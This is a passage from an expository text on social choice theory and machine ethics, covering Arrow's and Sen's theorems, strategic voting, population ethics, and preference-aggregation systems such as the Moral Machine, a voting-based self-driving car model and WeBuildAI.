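Mongin's objection to the bridge also applies here. Alice and Bob expect a combined utility of 54 from their bet, but it can yield only 30. Splitting the cake would yield 40 whatever its color. They agree to the bet only because each expects the other to lose. Two adults may be entitled to make such a bet over a cake, but reducing a district's flood protection because its residents were wrong about the weather is much harder to justify, especially if they never agreed to bet on it.

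## What do the impossibility theorems rule out for machines?

To weigh one district's utilities against another's, a town must make comparisons it may be unable to defend. It could avoid them by using only each district's ranking of the three flood plans.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **North** | A | B | C |
| **East** | B | C | A |
| **South** | C | A | B |

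North and South prefer A to B, North and East prefer B to C, and East and South prefer C to A. Every plan loses to another by two votes to one. The Marquis de Condorcet described such majority cycles in 1785.

A machine that compared the plans two at a time would still end up with one, but the order of the comparisons would determine which, so whoever set the order would control the choice. If the machine starts with A against B, A wins and then loses to C, so it chooses C. Starting with B against C leads to A, and starting with C against A leads to B.

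Each district can have any of six rankings, and 12 of the 216 possible combinations produce a cycle, or about 6 percent if all combinations are equally likely. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, cycles become more common with more voters and options under that assumption, but even small systematic departures from it can make them much rarer.

### Arrow's theorem

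In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any other rule could turn people's rankings into a group ranking without such trouble. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) lists the five conditions he set:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule can handle any rankings that people might have.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
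- The Pareto condition: the group's ranking follows unanimous preferences.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two. If nobody changes their mind about A and B, a change of opinion about C can't affect the group's order of A and B.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose preferences the group's ranking always follows, whatever everyone else wants.

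Arrow proved that no rule meets all five when there are three or more options. Majority voting between pairs meets every condition except social ordering. The conditions clash because independence makes a rule settle each pair of options separately, while social ordering requires the separate results to fit together. For three districts, the proof goes roughly like this:

1. In the cycle above, no ranking can agree with all three majorities. Suppose the town's ranking fails to put A above B, though North and South both prefer A. Either it puts B above A, so that East has prevailed alone against the others, or it ties the two plans.
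2. A tie also lets East prevail alone. Imagine that North and South both rank the plans A, C, B, while East ranks them B, A, C. No district has changed its order of A and B, so by independence the two are still tied. Everyone prefers A to C, so the town must put A above C, and therefore B above C as well. Only East prefers B to C.
3. Prevailing alone on one pair spreads to the others. Suppose East prevails alone for B over A. Let East rank the plans B, A, C, and let North and South put A first. The town puts B above A because East prevails, and A above C because everyone agrees, so it must put B above C. North and South could have ranked B and C either way, so by independence East always gets its way when it prefers B to C. Similar steps cover every other pair, which makes East a dictator.

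If the town had gone against a different majority, the same steps would have shown that North or South was the dictator. With more voters, a similar argument starts from a group that always gets its way and shrinks it until one person is left.

In an example from Amartya Sen, two people can divide a cake 99–1, 50–50 or 1–99, and each wants as much as possible. Arrow's conditions other than non-dictatorship make one of them a dictator, so an equal split can never come first. Two people could rank three colors of paint in the same way, so the rankings alone don't show that the middle option is a fair compromise.

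The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Solomonic Judgment vs Sophists Economists and Calculators* adds the biblical case of two women who each claim the same child. One would rather give him up than see him cut in half, while the other would rather see him cut in half than let her rival raise him. Solomon uses their opinions of this third option to choose between the women, which independence forbids. He was right to, and a machine that treated preferences as evidence about the people who hold them would sometimes have to do the same.

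### Does Arrow's theorem refute utilitarian machines?

Arrow's theorem applies to rules that receive only ordinal information, so it does not rule out a utilitarian machine that calculates what is best for a group from people's utilities. The sum of utilities meets all five of Arrow's conditions when they are restated for utilities. It works for any utilities, always produces a ranking, follows unanimous preferences and has no dictator. It is also independent of irrelevant alternatives, since B's total of 14 is higher than A's 13 whatever anyone thinks of C.

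Arrow's framework also assumes, without listing it as a condition, that the group's ranking stays the same if everyone's individual ranking does. Summing utilities violates this assumption. Tripling South's utilities changes the town's choice from plan B to plan A without changing any of the three districts' rankings. Arrow excluded such rules because he thought that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning."

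Measuring each person's preferences better doesn't by itself avoid Arrow's impossibility result. Sen proved in 1970 that the result still holds if a rule uses cardinal information about each person but can't compare people. It no longer holds once the rule can make the comparisons between people needed to add up utilities or apply maximin. A designer therefore can't avoid the result by asking every resident about more gambles. The designer has to justify a way of comparing residents' utilities, which Harsanyi's theorem doesn't supply either.

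Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki proposed that voters grade each option, for example from "excellent" to "terrible," and that the group rank options by their median grade. If the districts' utilities were grades out of 10, the medians would be 3 for A, 6 for B and 4 for C, so B would win. This method doesn't require adding utilities, and it meets all of Arrow's conditions once we restate them for grades, but voters must mean the same thing by the same grade. If each person may have a completely different threshold for "good," the grades contain no more usable information than rankings, and a theorem closely related to Arrow's applies. Jeremy, the program with five levels of pleasure, also relied on people meaning the same thing by each level.

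In *Formalisation and Evaluation of Properties for Consequentialist Machine Ethics*, a paper from the 2024 IJCAI conference on AI, Limarga, Song and colleagues turned seven axioms from social choice theory into tests for ethical machines. They treat an ethical principle as a filter that receives a list of plans and returns the permissible ones. Their example is a robot in a burning building that can evacuate the employees, put out the fire and call the fire department, in any order. Most of the axioms require the filter to stay consistent when the list changes. For example, one requires a permissible plan to stay permissible when other plans are removed from the list. Another requires the filter to always permit at least one plan.

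The utilitarian filter, which permits whatever plans lead to the most good, passed all seven tests. Three filters based on avoiding harm each failed two, including the requirement to always permit at least one plan. For example, if the robot must avoid both injuries and further fire damage, it has no permissible plan, because evacuating first lets the fire spread and fighting the fire first lets people get hurt.

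This endorsement is weaker than it sounds, because any procedure that picks the highest number on a fixed scale will pass tests of this kind, and Limarga and colleagues give the robot a single number for how good each outcome is. Even the axiom they name after Arrow concerns the consistency of one chooser, so passing it doesn't show that the machine can combine several people's interests. It's also debatable whether a machine should always find some plan permissible, since one that reports that every option is unacceptable at least gives people a reason to step in.

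### Ways out that need only rankings

A town that won't compare utilities can still avoid the theorem's conclusion if its residents' preferences are similar enough. Suppose the plans differed only in the height of a levee, and each district had a favorite height and liked others less the farther they were from it. Such preferences are called single-peaked. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that, with an odd number of voters who have such preferences, majority voting never produces a cycle and the median voter's favorite wins. If the districts' favorites are 2, 3 and 6 meters, 3 meters wins because two of the three districts prefer it to anything lower and two prefer it to anything higher.

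Morreau (2025) points out in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* that the rankings in a majority cycle aren't single-peaked however we line up the options. If preferences over the three flood plans were single-peaked, no district would rank the middle plan last, but each plan is some district's last choice. This way out depends on what residents happen to want, so a designer has to check their rankings instead of assuming they are single-peaked.

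The town could also settle for a partial ranking, which leaves some pairs of plans unranked. The simplest version ranks one plan above another only if everyone prefers it. In the flood example it ranks nothing, because the districts disagree about every pair. The town could instead rank every pair but let ties be inconsistent, so that A can tie with B and B with C while A beats C. Allan Gibbard proved that any such rule meeting Arrow's other conditions creates an oligarchy, a group whose members get their way whenever they all agree and each have a veto.

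According to Reddy in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence with Human Values*, Anton Korinek and Avital Balwit are more hopeful about partial rankings. They argue that an AI system can follow the values a society broadly shares, such as avoiding loss of life, and fall back on fundamental rights where people disagree. This would rule out many disasters but help less with ordinary politics, which is mostly about the pairs of options that a partial ranking leaves unranked.

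The town could also pick a district at random and adopt its favorite plan. Every district would have the same influence, and none could gain by lying about its favorite. Another method, maximal lotteries, sets the odds using the size of the majorities, and in this cycle it also gives each plan a one-third chance. With either method, the expected total would be 12, the average of 13, 14 and 9, compared with 14 for plan B. One district would still get its worst plan, and the town could only explain that the district had lost the draw. That may be acceptable when no better reason exists, but a draw would have been a poor way for Solomon to decide who should raise the child, because one of the two women was the mother.

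### Unanimity against private choices

In 1970, Sen proved another impossibility theorem, which also applies to utilitarian machines. In his example, two people, Lewd and Prude, have preferences about who should read a scandalous novel. Lewd's first choice is that Prude reads it, his second is that he reads it himself, and his last is that nobody does. Prude's first choice is that nobody reads it, his second is that he reads it himself, and his last is that Lewd does.

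If people may decide what they read, Lewd reading the book must rank above nobody reading it, because Lewd wants to read it and that is Lewd's own business. Nobody reading it must also rank above Prude reading it, because Prude doesn't want to. But both would rather Prude read it than Lewd, so the Pareto condition ranks Prude reading it above Lewd reading it. These three rankings form a cycle. Sen proved that no rule can handle every combination of preferences, avoid cycles, respect unanimous preferences and give even two people the final say over one private matter each.

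The theorem doesn't use independence, and comparable utilities don't help. Suppose the two have these utilities:

| | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lewd** | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| **Prude** | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| **Total** | **16** | 6 | 10 |

A machine that adds these up will have Prude read the book, even though he would rather not read it. It will respect private choices only when doing so happens to give the highest total.

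One reply is to ignore meddlesome preferences about other people's lives. Lewd's wish that Prude read the book would then not count. But a machine can't recognize a meddlesome preference from a ranking or a number alone. It also needs information about what the preference concerns. Someone also has to decide where private life ends, because some preferences about what other people do, such as a neighbor's wish that you not pump water into the street, are not meddlesome.

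Other critics think Sen described rights wrongly. If a right is simply control over one's own choice, a machine respects it by leaving the choice alone, however it ranks the outcomes. Lewd will then read the book and Prude won't. This outcome has the lowest total in the table, and both like it less than having Prude read the book. It seems acceptable for the sake of letting people choose their own books, but the designer has to set some limits on the calculation before it begins.

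### Arrow and Sen applied to language models

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applies both theorems to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a language model to give answers like the ones people preferred when comparing its earlier answers. He concludes from Arrow's theorem that no voting rule can align a model with many people's values while meeting democratic norms, and from Sen's that a model aligned with everyone will always violate some user's private preferences. He recommends that developers disclose the voting rule they use and build models for specific groups of users instead of one for everybody.

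The theorems are sound, but Mishra's examples don't illustrate them well. In one, three groups of 30, 45 and 25 percent rank three answers, and Mishra reports that majority rule picks the second. But 55 percent prefer the first answer to the second, 75 percent the second to the third, and 70 percent the third to the first, so there is no majority winner. In the example for Sen's theorem, two people judge three statements about whether a political party is fascist. The preferences Mishra gives them lead to a consistent ranking, so there is no paradox. The example also doesn't involve a private matter, such as what someone reads.

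The conclusion about private preferences is also too strong. Sen's theorem shows that no rule can guarantee private choices for every possible combination of preferences, but an actual group of users may not run into a conflict. A chatbot can also answer two users differently, so it needn't impose one person's taste on the other. Mishra's advice to build narrower models makes use of this. His case for disclosure is stronger. Since no voting rule has every desirable property, users have good reason to ask which rule a developer chose and which properties it lacks.

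*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) takes a more constructive view than Mishra. It treats Arrow's theorem as the start of a large literature on what weakening his conditions makes possible, and recommends using that literature. Other researchers have gone back to maximizing welfare. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves that, in a standard simplified model of people's preferences, maximizing welfare is a linear optimization problem, which computers can solve efficiently.

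Baum and Slavkovik (2025) argue in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that developers can't avoid moral philosophy by collecting preferences. Someone has to decide whose preferences count, how to measure them and which rule combines them, and each of these is a moral decision. The impossibility theorems support this argument because they show that no rule is so clearly best that a developer could adopt it without taking a side.

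### When people have a reason to lie

So far we have assumed that the machine has people's true preferences. If it has to rely on what they report, they may not answer honestly. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that if a voting rule accepts any rankings, always picks a single winner and lets at least three options win, then either it has a dictator or some voter can sometimes get a better result by submitting a false ranking.

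Under the Borda rule, which ranks an option by how often voters prefer it to the other options, a voter can gain by misreporting their preferences. With four options, each voter in effect gives 4 points to their favorite, then 3, 2 and 1. Suppose one voter ranks the options A, B, C, D, and two others rank them B, A, C, D. B wins by 11 points to 10. If the first voter pretends to like B least, B drops to 9 points and A wins. Borda supposedly answered this objection by saying that he had designed his method for honest people.

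Adding up reported utilities makes lying even easier. Suppose the flood machine accepts any number from 0 to 10. South's honest report of 3 for A, 0 for B and 4 for C leads to plan B, its worst. If it reports 0, 0 and 10, the totals are 10 for A, 14 for B and 15 for C, and South gets C, its favorite. The other districts can exaggerate too, and then the totals no longer measure anyone's welfare.

Voters often can't exploit these opportunities, because they don't know how others will vote and can't work out the best lie. For some rules, finding a successful lie is computationally hard in the worst case. These obstacles would be weaker if AI agents voted for residents, since the agents could gather more information and test more false reports. If preferences are single-peaked, however, choosing the median favorite gives nobody a reason to lie. In the levee example, the district that wants 6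 meters can't raise the median by asking for 10.

Not all strategic voting is harmful. Keith Dowding and Martin van Hees defend voters who vote for a compromise candidate they prefer to the likely winner, as some Ralph Nader supporters did in 2000 when they chose Al Gore.

People can also bias a machine without lying about their preferences. Seth Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, warns that someone could manipulate a society's values to bias the AI systems that follow them. A voting rule that rewarded honesty would not prevent this, because people would be sincerely reporting values that someone else had shaped.

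### Majorities that contradict each other

An explicit ethical agent is supposed to cite reasons for its decisions. If it takes those reasons from a group, they may not support the group's conclusion. Suppose the town has agreed to build a new levee only if the old one is unsafe and the new one is affordable. Each district sends one delegate to decide.

| | Is the old levee unsafe? | Is a new one affordable? | Should the town build? |
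|---|---|---|---|
| **North** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **East** | Yes | No | No |
| **South** | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

Each delegate is consistent, but the majority accepts both reasons for building and still rejects building. Mongin (2018), in *Judgment Aggregation*, traces this problem from the doctrinal paradox, which Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described for courts, to Philip Pettit's more general discursive dilemma. Christian List and Pettit turned it into an impossibility theorem in 2002. Roughly, no procedure can take every consistent set of judgments as input, treat all people and all questions alike, settle each question only by people's judgments on that question, and always give complete and consistent answers.

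If the town votes only on the two reasons and derives the decision from them, it will build a levee that two of its three delegates oppose. If it votes only on whether to build, the machine will have no agreed reasons to cite for the result. The first method seems better when the town owes people an explanation, but it gives a lot of power to whoever divides the decision into questions.

A machine could also ask for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. If each delegate's probabilities are consistent, their averages will be too, so this contradiction disappears. But the machine would then be combining beliefs as well as values, and Hylland and Zeckhauser's theorem shows that it could choose one plan when every delegate prefers another.

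### When the number of people varies

A machine that can compare people's utilities can escape Arrow's theorem, but it faces other impossibility results, from population ethics, if its decisions affect how many people will ever live. These results matter little for a flood plan that protects existing residents, but they could matter for a machine that advises on family policy or on risks to future generations.

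Suppose a life with a welfare of 0 is neither good nor bad for the person who lives it, and a life at 1 or 2 is barely worth living. Compare three possible populations:

| | People | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| **X** | 1,000 at 100 | 100,000 | 100 |
| **Y** | 1,000 at 101 and 1,000,000 at 1 | 1,101,000 | about 1.1 |
| **Z** | 1,001,000 at 2 | 2,002,000 | 2 |

Y seems better than X, because the original thousand people are better off and everyone added has a life worth living. Z seems better than Y, because it has the same number of people, more total welfare and perfect equality, so it follows that Z is better than X. But most people think that a thousand excellent lives are better than any number of lives that are barely worth living. Parfit called the opposite view the Repugnant Conclusion. The three judgments form a cycle. Everyone's welfare in the table is known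 and fully comparable, so this time the cycle doesn't come from voting or a lack of information.

A machine that adds up welfare ranks Z first. It is consistent, but it accepts the Repugnant Conclusion. A machine that maximizes average welfare ranks X first and avoids that conclusion, but it can rank adding bad lives above adding good ones. Starting with 1,000 people at welfare level 10, it would choose to add 10 people at –5, whose lives are worse than nothing, over 1,000 people with good lives at 8, because the average would be about 9.85 in the first case and 9 in the second.

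According to Greaves and Ord, a series of impossibility theorems shows that every way of avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion leads to some other result that is hard to accept. These theorems allow a machine to rank populations, but they show that any ranking it uses will conflict with a judgment that most people would want to keep, and that better data about welfare won't remove the conflict.

### Should machines have uncertain objectives?

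Eckersley (2018) concludes that a system that makes high-stakes decisions about human lives should not have an objective function in the strict mathematical sense, meaning a single complete ranking of outcomes. He bases this conclusion on population ethics and accepts that Arrow's constraints may not apply to AI systems. He proposes uncertain objectives instead, such as a partial ranking or a set of complete rankings, each with some probability of being right.

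Eckersley proves that the impossibility theorems set a minimum amount of uncertainty. With the three populations, a machine can't be certain that Y is better than X and that Z is better than Y but only unsure whether X is better than Z. The first two judgments imply that the third is false, so a partial ranking has to leave at least two of the three uncertain. If the machine instead assigns probabilities to complete rankings, each ranking breaks at least one of the three judgments, so the probabilities of breaking each judgment add up to at least 1, and at least one of them must be 1/3 or more. With n such judgments, that minimum is 1/n.

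This is a reasonable response to the theorems. If several plausible judgments can't all be true, we should doubt some of them, and Greaves and Ord think any honest inquirer would be uncertain here. But the machine still has to act, and Eckersley leaves open how it should.

The usual answer, which Baum and Slavkovik describe, is to weight each moral theory's score for an option by the probability that the theory is right, then add the results. This undoes his proposal because it produces a single complete ranking again, which must break at least one of the three judgments. Large populations can also dominate the result. Suppose a machine is 99 percent confident that average welfare is what matters and 1 percent confident that total welfare is. X scores 98 points higher than Z on average welfare, which is weighted to 0.99 × 98, or about 97. Z scores 1,902,000 points higher than X on total welfare,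 which is weighted to 19,020. The machine therefore picks Z, even though it is almost sure that X is better. A designer could prevent this by rescaling the theories' scores, but would then need to justify a comparison between theories as well as between people.

Uncertain objectives make more difference if the machine doesn't combine them. It could act only when all the rankings it takes seriously agree, and otherwise ask people to decide. That would be sensible for a population policy that takes decades, but it would work badly for a pump controller during a storm, because leaving the pumps off while waiting for an answer may be the worst choice.

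In a pair of conjectures, Eckersley also suggests that uncertainty about objectives may be connected with avoiding severe unintended consequences from AI. His general advice against strict objective functions therefore goes further than his theorems. When a decision affects a fixed group of people whose utilities are comparable, neither Arrow's theorem nor population ethics gives a machine any reason to doubt the total utility it calculates. The machine should still be uncertain about its comparisons between people's utilities, because those may be wrong.

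## What happens when a machine learns its ethics from many people's votes?

Despite the impossibility theorems, a designer can still choose a voting rule and accept its flaws. Researchers have tried this with millions of people's judgments about self-driving cars and, on a smaller scale, with judgments about food donations and kidney transplants.

### The Moral Machine experiment

The Moral Machine is the online game that Jaques criticized for treating a policy as a single dilemma. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. According to PBS's *In a crash, should self-driving cars save passengers or pedestrians?*, more than two million people took part.

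Players judged 13 crashes per session. The crashes differed in nine factors: humans or pets, staying or swerving, passengers or pedestrians, more lives or fewer, men or women, young or old, legal crossers or jaywalkers, fit or less fit people, and high or low social status. Awad and colleagues then estimated how much each factor mattered, averaged over the others.

Players most strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Young characters' chance of survival was 49 percentage points higher than that of old ones, which means that players spared the young in roughly three out of four crashes that forced a choice between the two. Players also favored women over men and executives over homeless people, though less strongly.

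The 130 countries with at least 100 respondents fell into three clusters. The preference for the young was much weaker in an Eastern cluster that includes Japan, Indonesia and Pakistan, and stronger in a Southern cluster of mostly Latin American countries. Players from poorer countries with weaker institutions were more forgiving of jaywalkers. But among the 492,921 players who gave personal details, no division by age, gender, income, education, politics or religion reversed any of the nine preferences.

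The players volunteered, so they aren't a representative sample of their countries. Awad and colleagues reply that the more a country's culture differs from that of the United States, the more its players' answers differ from those of American players (a correlation of 0.49). This suggests that the answers reflect real differences between countries, but not that the players think like people in their country who never visited the site.

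Awad and colleagues also don't think policymakers must follow the results. They note that sparing children conflicts with the German ethics commission's ban on choosing by age, and warn of a backlash the first time a car sacrifices a child.

Shariff, one of the experimenters, responded in Inside Science to the objection that such crashes hardly ever happen. He said that a car's position on the road usually raises no dilemma, but that over millions of trips it determines whether more cyclists or more passengers die. That is a good reason to study the question, but it also supports Jaques, because Shariff is describing a choice of policy, and the game's players never saw a policy.

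### A voting system for cars

Awad and colleagues wanted to understand people. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used data from the same website to automate the decision, in four steps:

1. Collect comparisons. They had 18,254,285 from 1,303,778 people, or about 14 each.
2. Learn a model of each voter. The system describes an outcome with 23 numbers, such as how many girls or female doctors would die. For each voter, it finds the 23 weights that best explain the voter's answers. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results gives the outcome's score.
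3. Average all the voters' weights to get a single model.
4. Apply a voting rule to each new dilemma, using the averaged model. The car would do this only if it had no way to avoid the crash and the law didn't settle the matter.

Suppose a voter's weights are –1 for each adult killed and –2 for each child. Killing one child then scores –2 and killing three adults scores –3. People don't always answer consistently, so the model adds random noise to every score. With the amount of noise Noothigattu and colleagues assume, the one-point gap means this voter would sacrifice the child 84 percent of the time.

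For the fourth step, they proved that the choice of voting rule hardly matters. Any rule that treats all voters alike and all options alike, and never ranks an option lower for gaining support, will accept the option with the highest score in the averaged model. The car therefore needs only one quick calculation, even though more than a million people have voted.

This makes the system more like a utilitarian calculator than its name suggests. Averaging everyone's weights and then scoring the options ranks them exactly as adding up every voter's own scores would. The system still makes comparisons between people, but they are hard to see. Because the model assumes the same noise for everyone, it gives larger weights to people who answer more consistently, so they have more influence.

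An example with three voters shows how this differs from an ordinary vote. The first two voters have the weights above, and the third gives each child killed a weight of –6.

| | Killing one child | Killing three adults | Would sacrifice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Voter 1** | –2 | –3 | the child |
| **Voter 2** | –2 | –3 | the child |
| **Voter 3** | –6 | –3 | the adults |
| **Average** | –3.33 | –3 | **the adults** |

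Two of the three voters would sacrifice the child, but the averaged model sacrifices the adults. The theorem about voting rules doesn't prevent this, because it applies to imaginary voters drawn from the averaged model, not to the three real ones.

Noothigattu and colleagues tested how often such a mismatch occurs. In 3,000 dilemmas, they compared the averaged model's choice with the result of applying the Borda rule to the separate voter models. The choices matched 98.2 percent of the time with two options and 95.1 percent with ten, so averaging rarely changed the result.

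However, both sides of that test use the same learned models, so it can't show whether those models describe the voters correctly. Nobody knows what the 1.3 million people would have chosen together. With simulated voters, whose true preferences are known, the learned models led to the right winner 84.3 percent of the time after 30 comparisons each and 92.4 percent after 100. The real voters made about 14 comparisons each, fewer than the number of weights the system had to estimate for each of them. A later method that assumes voters have something in common predicts their answers better.

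Noothigattu and colleagues admit that some players may have answered carelessly, but they expect much of this noise to cancel out, as random mistakes do in a large crowd. A prejudice that most players share would remain, and the 23 numbers include people's gender and profession. They acknowledge that this is contentious and describe their system as a proof of concept.

### How averaging treats a minority

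*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) examines how averaging affects voters who disagree with the majority. It simplifies the problem to two groups, with everyone in a group thinking alike, and gives every voter's weights the same overall size so that nobody has extra influence, as the third voter above did.

Suppose that 70 percent of a valley's residents care only about keeping homes dry, and the other 30 percent, the farmers, care only about keeping fields dry. A machine that averages their preferences gives each home a weight of 0.7 and each field a weight of 0.3. If one plan saves 10 more homes and another saves 20 more fields, the machine chooses the first plan, by a score of 7 to 6. It chooses the farmers' plan only when the ratio of extra fields to extra homes is greater than 7 to 3. Under the distribution of ratios that Feffer and colleagues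 assume, this would happen in about 26 percent of disputes, somewhat less than the farmers' 30 percent share of the population.

In the general formula, each group's weights form an arrow, with homes along one axis and fields along the other. The minority's share of victories is the angle between the average arrow and the majority's arrow, divided by the angle between the two groups' arrows. In the valley, these angles are 23.2 and 90 degrees. The table shows the results for a 30 percent minority whose preferences differ from the majority's by varying amounts.

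| Angle between the groups | Pairs of options they disagree on | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 50% | 26% |
| 120° | 67% | 21% |
| 150° | 83% | 13% |
| 170° | 94% | 4% |
| 180° | 100% | 0% |

The more the groups disagree, the less the average serves the minority, even though that is when the minority most needs protection. When the arrows representing the groups' preferences point in opposite directions, the minority's votes shorten the average arrow but don't change its direction.

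A majority vote on each dispute would give the farmers nothing, so averaging is better for them as long as everyone is honest. But the homeowners can do better by lying. If they report a weight of –0.43 for a dry field, as though it were a bad thing, and 0.90 for a home, the average weight for a field becomes 0.7 × –0.43 + 0.3 × 1, or about 0. The machine then gives fields no weight, and nothing the farmers report can improve their position.

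Feffer and colleagues proved that whenever the majority and minority reach an equilibrium, in which neither can gain by changing its report, the majority wins every dispute. With a 30 percent minority, an equilibrium exists unless the groups disagree on more than about 86 percent of pairs.

People playing an online game have little reason to lie in this way, and they answer questions about crashes instead of stating their weights. They would have a reason to lie once their answers controlled real cars or pumps. According to Feffer and colleagues, the members of a group wouldn't need to conspire if they knew the size of each group and which way the average leaned.

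Taking the median of each weight instead removes the reason to lie in this example, but the majority then wins every dispute even when everyone is honest. Using the model of one randomly chosen resident gives the farmers their full 30 percent of the influence and also rewards honesty, but it leaves serious decisions to chance. Feffer and colleagues doubt that a better formula can reconcile people whose values really conflict, and want them to be able to debate the matter as well.

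### Systems built with the people affected

The Moral Machine was open to anyone who visited its website, but Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, worked with people who had a stake in the decision. Their partner, 412 Food Rescue, is a nonprofit in Pittsburgh that sends donated food to hundreds of organizations, such as food pantries. Someone has to decide where each donation goes, and sending food where the need is greatest may mean a longer drive for a volunteer.

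A few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees helped build models of their own views. Noothigattu and colleagues report that many of them answered up to 100 comparisons, and that the resulting models predicted their choices with roughly 90 percent accuracy. For each donation, every person's model ranks the possible recipients, and the Borda rule combines the rankings. Because the models stay separate, a person whose model has larger weights doesn't gain more influence.

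The Borda rule can also help a minority. Suppose three volunteers' models rank a nearby pantry first, a suburban one second and a remote one third, while two recipients' models rank the suburban pantry first, the remote one second and the nearby one third. If first, second and third place earn 3, 2 and 1 points, the suburban pantry beats the nearby one by 12 points to 11, although most of the models put the nearby pantry first. The volunteers could make the nearby pantry win by ranking the suburban one last.

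Participants in *WeBuildAI* felt confident that the models represented their beliefs. *WeBuildAI* reports that taking part in the design made the procedure fairer, improved how the algorithm distributed food, and exposed inconsistencies in the organization's own decisions. This is encouraging, but everyone involved wanted the food to reach people who needed it, and a town divided over which district to flood would be a harder test.

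Noothigattu and colleagues also describe a study of kidney exchange by Freedman and colleagues. In a kidney exchange, patients swap donors when their own willing donors are incompatible with them. The researchers asked 289 online workers, not patients or doctors, to compare eight simplified types of patient, and turned the answers into a weight for each type. A computer used the weights only to break ties between plans that gave kidneys to the largest possible number of patients.

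If nine out of ten people would treat a young patient before an old one, this method makes the young patient's weight nine times as large. But all nine might think the difference between the two patients is tiny. Noothigattu and colleagues point out that the share of people who prefer one patient doesn't measure how much more society gains by treating that patient. Confusing the two is less dangerous here than elsewhere, because the weights can never reduce the number of transplants.

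None of these systems governs a community by vote. Noothigattu and colleagues ran theirs on stored data, and they call the kidney study another proof of concept. *The Right to AI* (2025), which reviews nine participatory projects, lists WeBuildAI's outcome as prototype algorithms. In 2024, Seth Baum wrote that few systems of this kind were operating and that researchers were their main users. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests using WeBuildAI's method to let models from many contributors vote on a decision, but does not put collective governance of this kind into practice.

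### Three choices that come before the vote

Seth Baum's *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) had already set out the three moral decisions that Kevin Baum and Slavkovik say developers can't avoid. Seth Baum calls them standing (whose views count), measurement (how to identify those views) and aggregation (how to combine them).

A self-driving car that learns how fast to drive from its passengers leaves out the views of other people who breathe its exhaust. About a quarter of the world's people are under 15, and elections usually exclude them. Future generations can't vote, though they may vastly outnumber us. Baum also considers livestock, whose treatment might improve if farm robots learned from the animals as well as the farmers, and AI systems, which could outvote humanity if someone made enough copies of them.

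How a designer measures people's views matters because people don't have one consistent set of them. An environmentalist who drives fast will seem to favor speed if the car observes her driving, and low emissions if it gives her a questionnaire. Baum cites a review of 41 studies that tried to measure how much less people value future gains and losses than present ones. The estimated yearly discount rates ranged from –6 percent to infinity. Suppose a levee would prevent 100 units of flood damage 50 years from now. That benefit is worth about 2,200 units today at –6 percent, about 9 at 5 percent, and nothing at an infinite rate. The town's decision could depend on which study the designer trusted.

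Combining many people's votes brings the problems of voting rules, along with some that are easier to miss. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from whoever talked to it, so a small group of persistent users taught it to be obscene. Giving each person one vote would have prevented that, but it can leave minorities unprotected.

In the Moral Machine data that Awad and colleagues compared, the number of respondents per country ranged from 101 to 448,125. Averaging over people would give the largest group more than 4,000 times the influence of the smallest, while averaging over countries would give them equal influence. Since the clusters of countries differ in how much weight they give to age, the two averages could lead to cars that make different decisions.

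If people voted on these three questions too, someone would still have to decide who takes part in that vote and how to count it. Baum's example is that women first gained suffrage because men voted for it. Designers who say that crowds make better decisions would also need a standard for "better" that doesn't come from the crowd.

Baum concludes that collecting votes reduces how much designers impose their own views but can't eliminate it. He adds that a decision such as whether to count future generations may matter more than whether the machine takes votes or follows a fixed theory like utilitarianism. That seems right for climate policy or a levee built to last a century. It is less convincing for WeBuildAI, where it was fairly clear whom the donations affected, and letting those people decide made a real difference.

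### Changing the society instead of the machine

In his 2024 paper warning about the manipulation of a society's values, Seth Baum sorts the methods by whether they affect the system's design or its operation. Designers can give standing only to their allies, ask loaded questions, or group people in a way that favors one side, as politicians do when they gerrymander. Outsiders can hack the system or trick its designers. Once the system is running, manipulators can keep opponents from taking part, spread propaganda, or, in the extreme case, kill everyone who disagrees.

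In that extreme case, a machine designed to follow the values of everyone now alive could work perfectly and still reflect only the survivors' values. Baum argues that past violence already has this effect. Indigenous peoples tend to place more value on nature and future generations than other populations do, and without the genocides they suffered, those values would have more weight in any count taken today.

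Teachers and campaigners can legitimately try to change people's values, so a designer needs a standard for telling persuasion from abuse. Baum argues that this standard can't come from the society's combined values, because manipulation may already have altered them. A town could at least use its existing laws, which forbid violence and fraud whatever the machine's voters think. Laws help less against propaganda, because much of it is legal.

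### Where the moral choices go

Kevin Baum and Slavkovik explain why collecting votes doesn't remove moral choices. They distinguish three kinds of aggregation. Value aggregation combines the considerations for and against an option. Uncertainty aggregation weights moral theories by their probability and handles doubts about the facts the same way. Social aggregation combines the views of different people.

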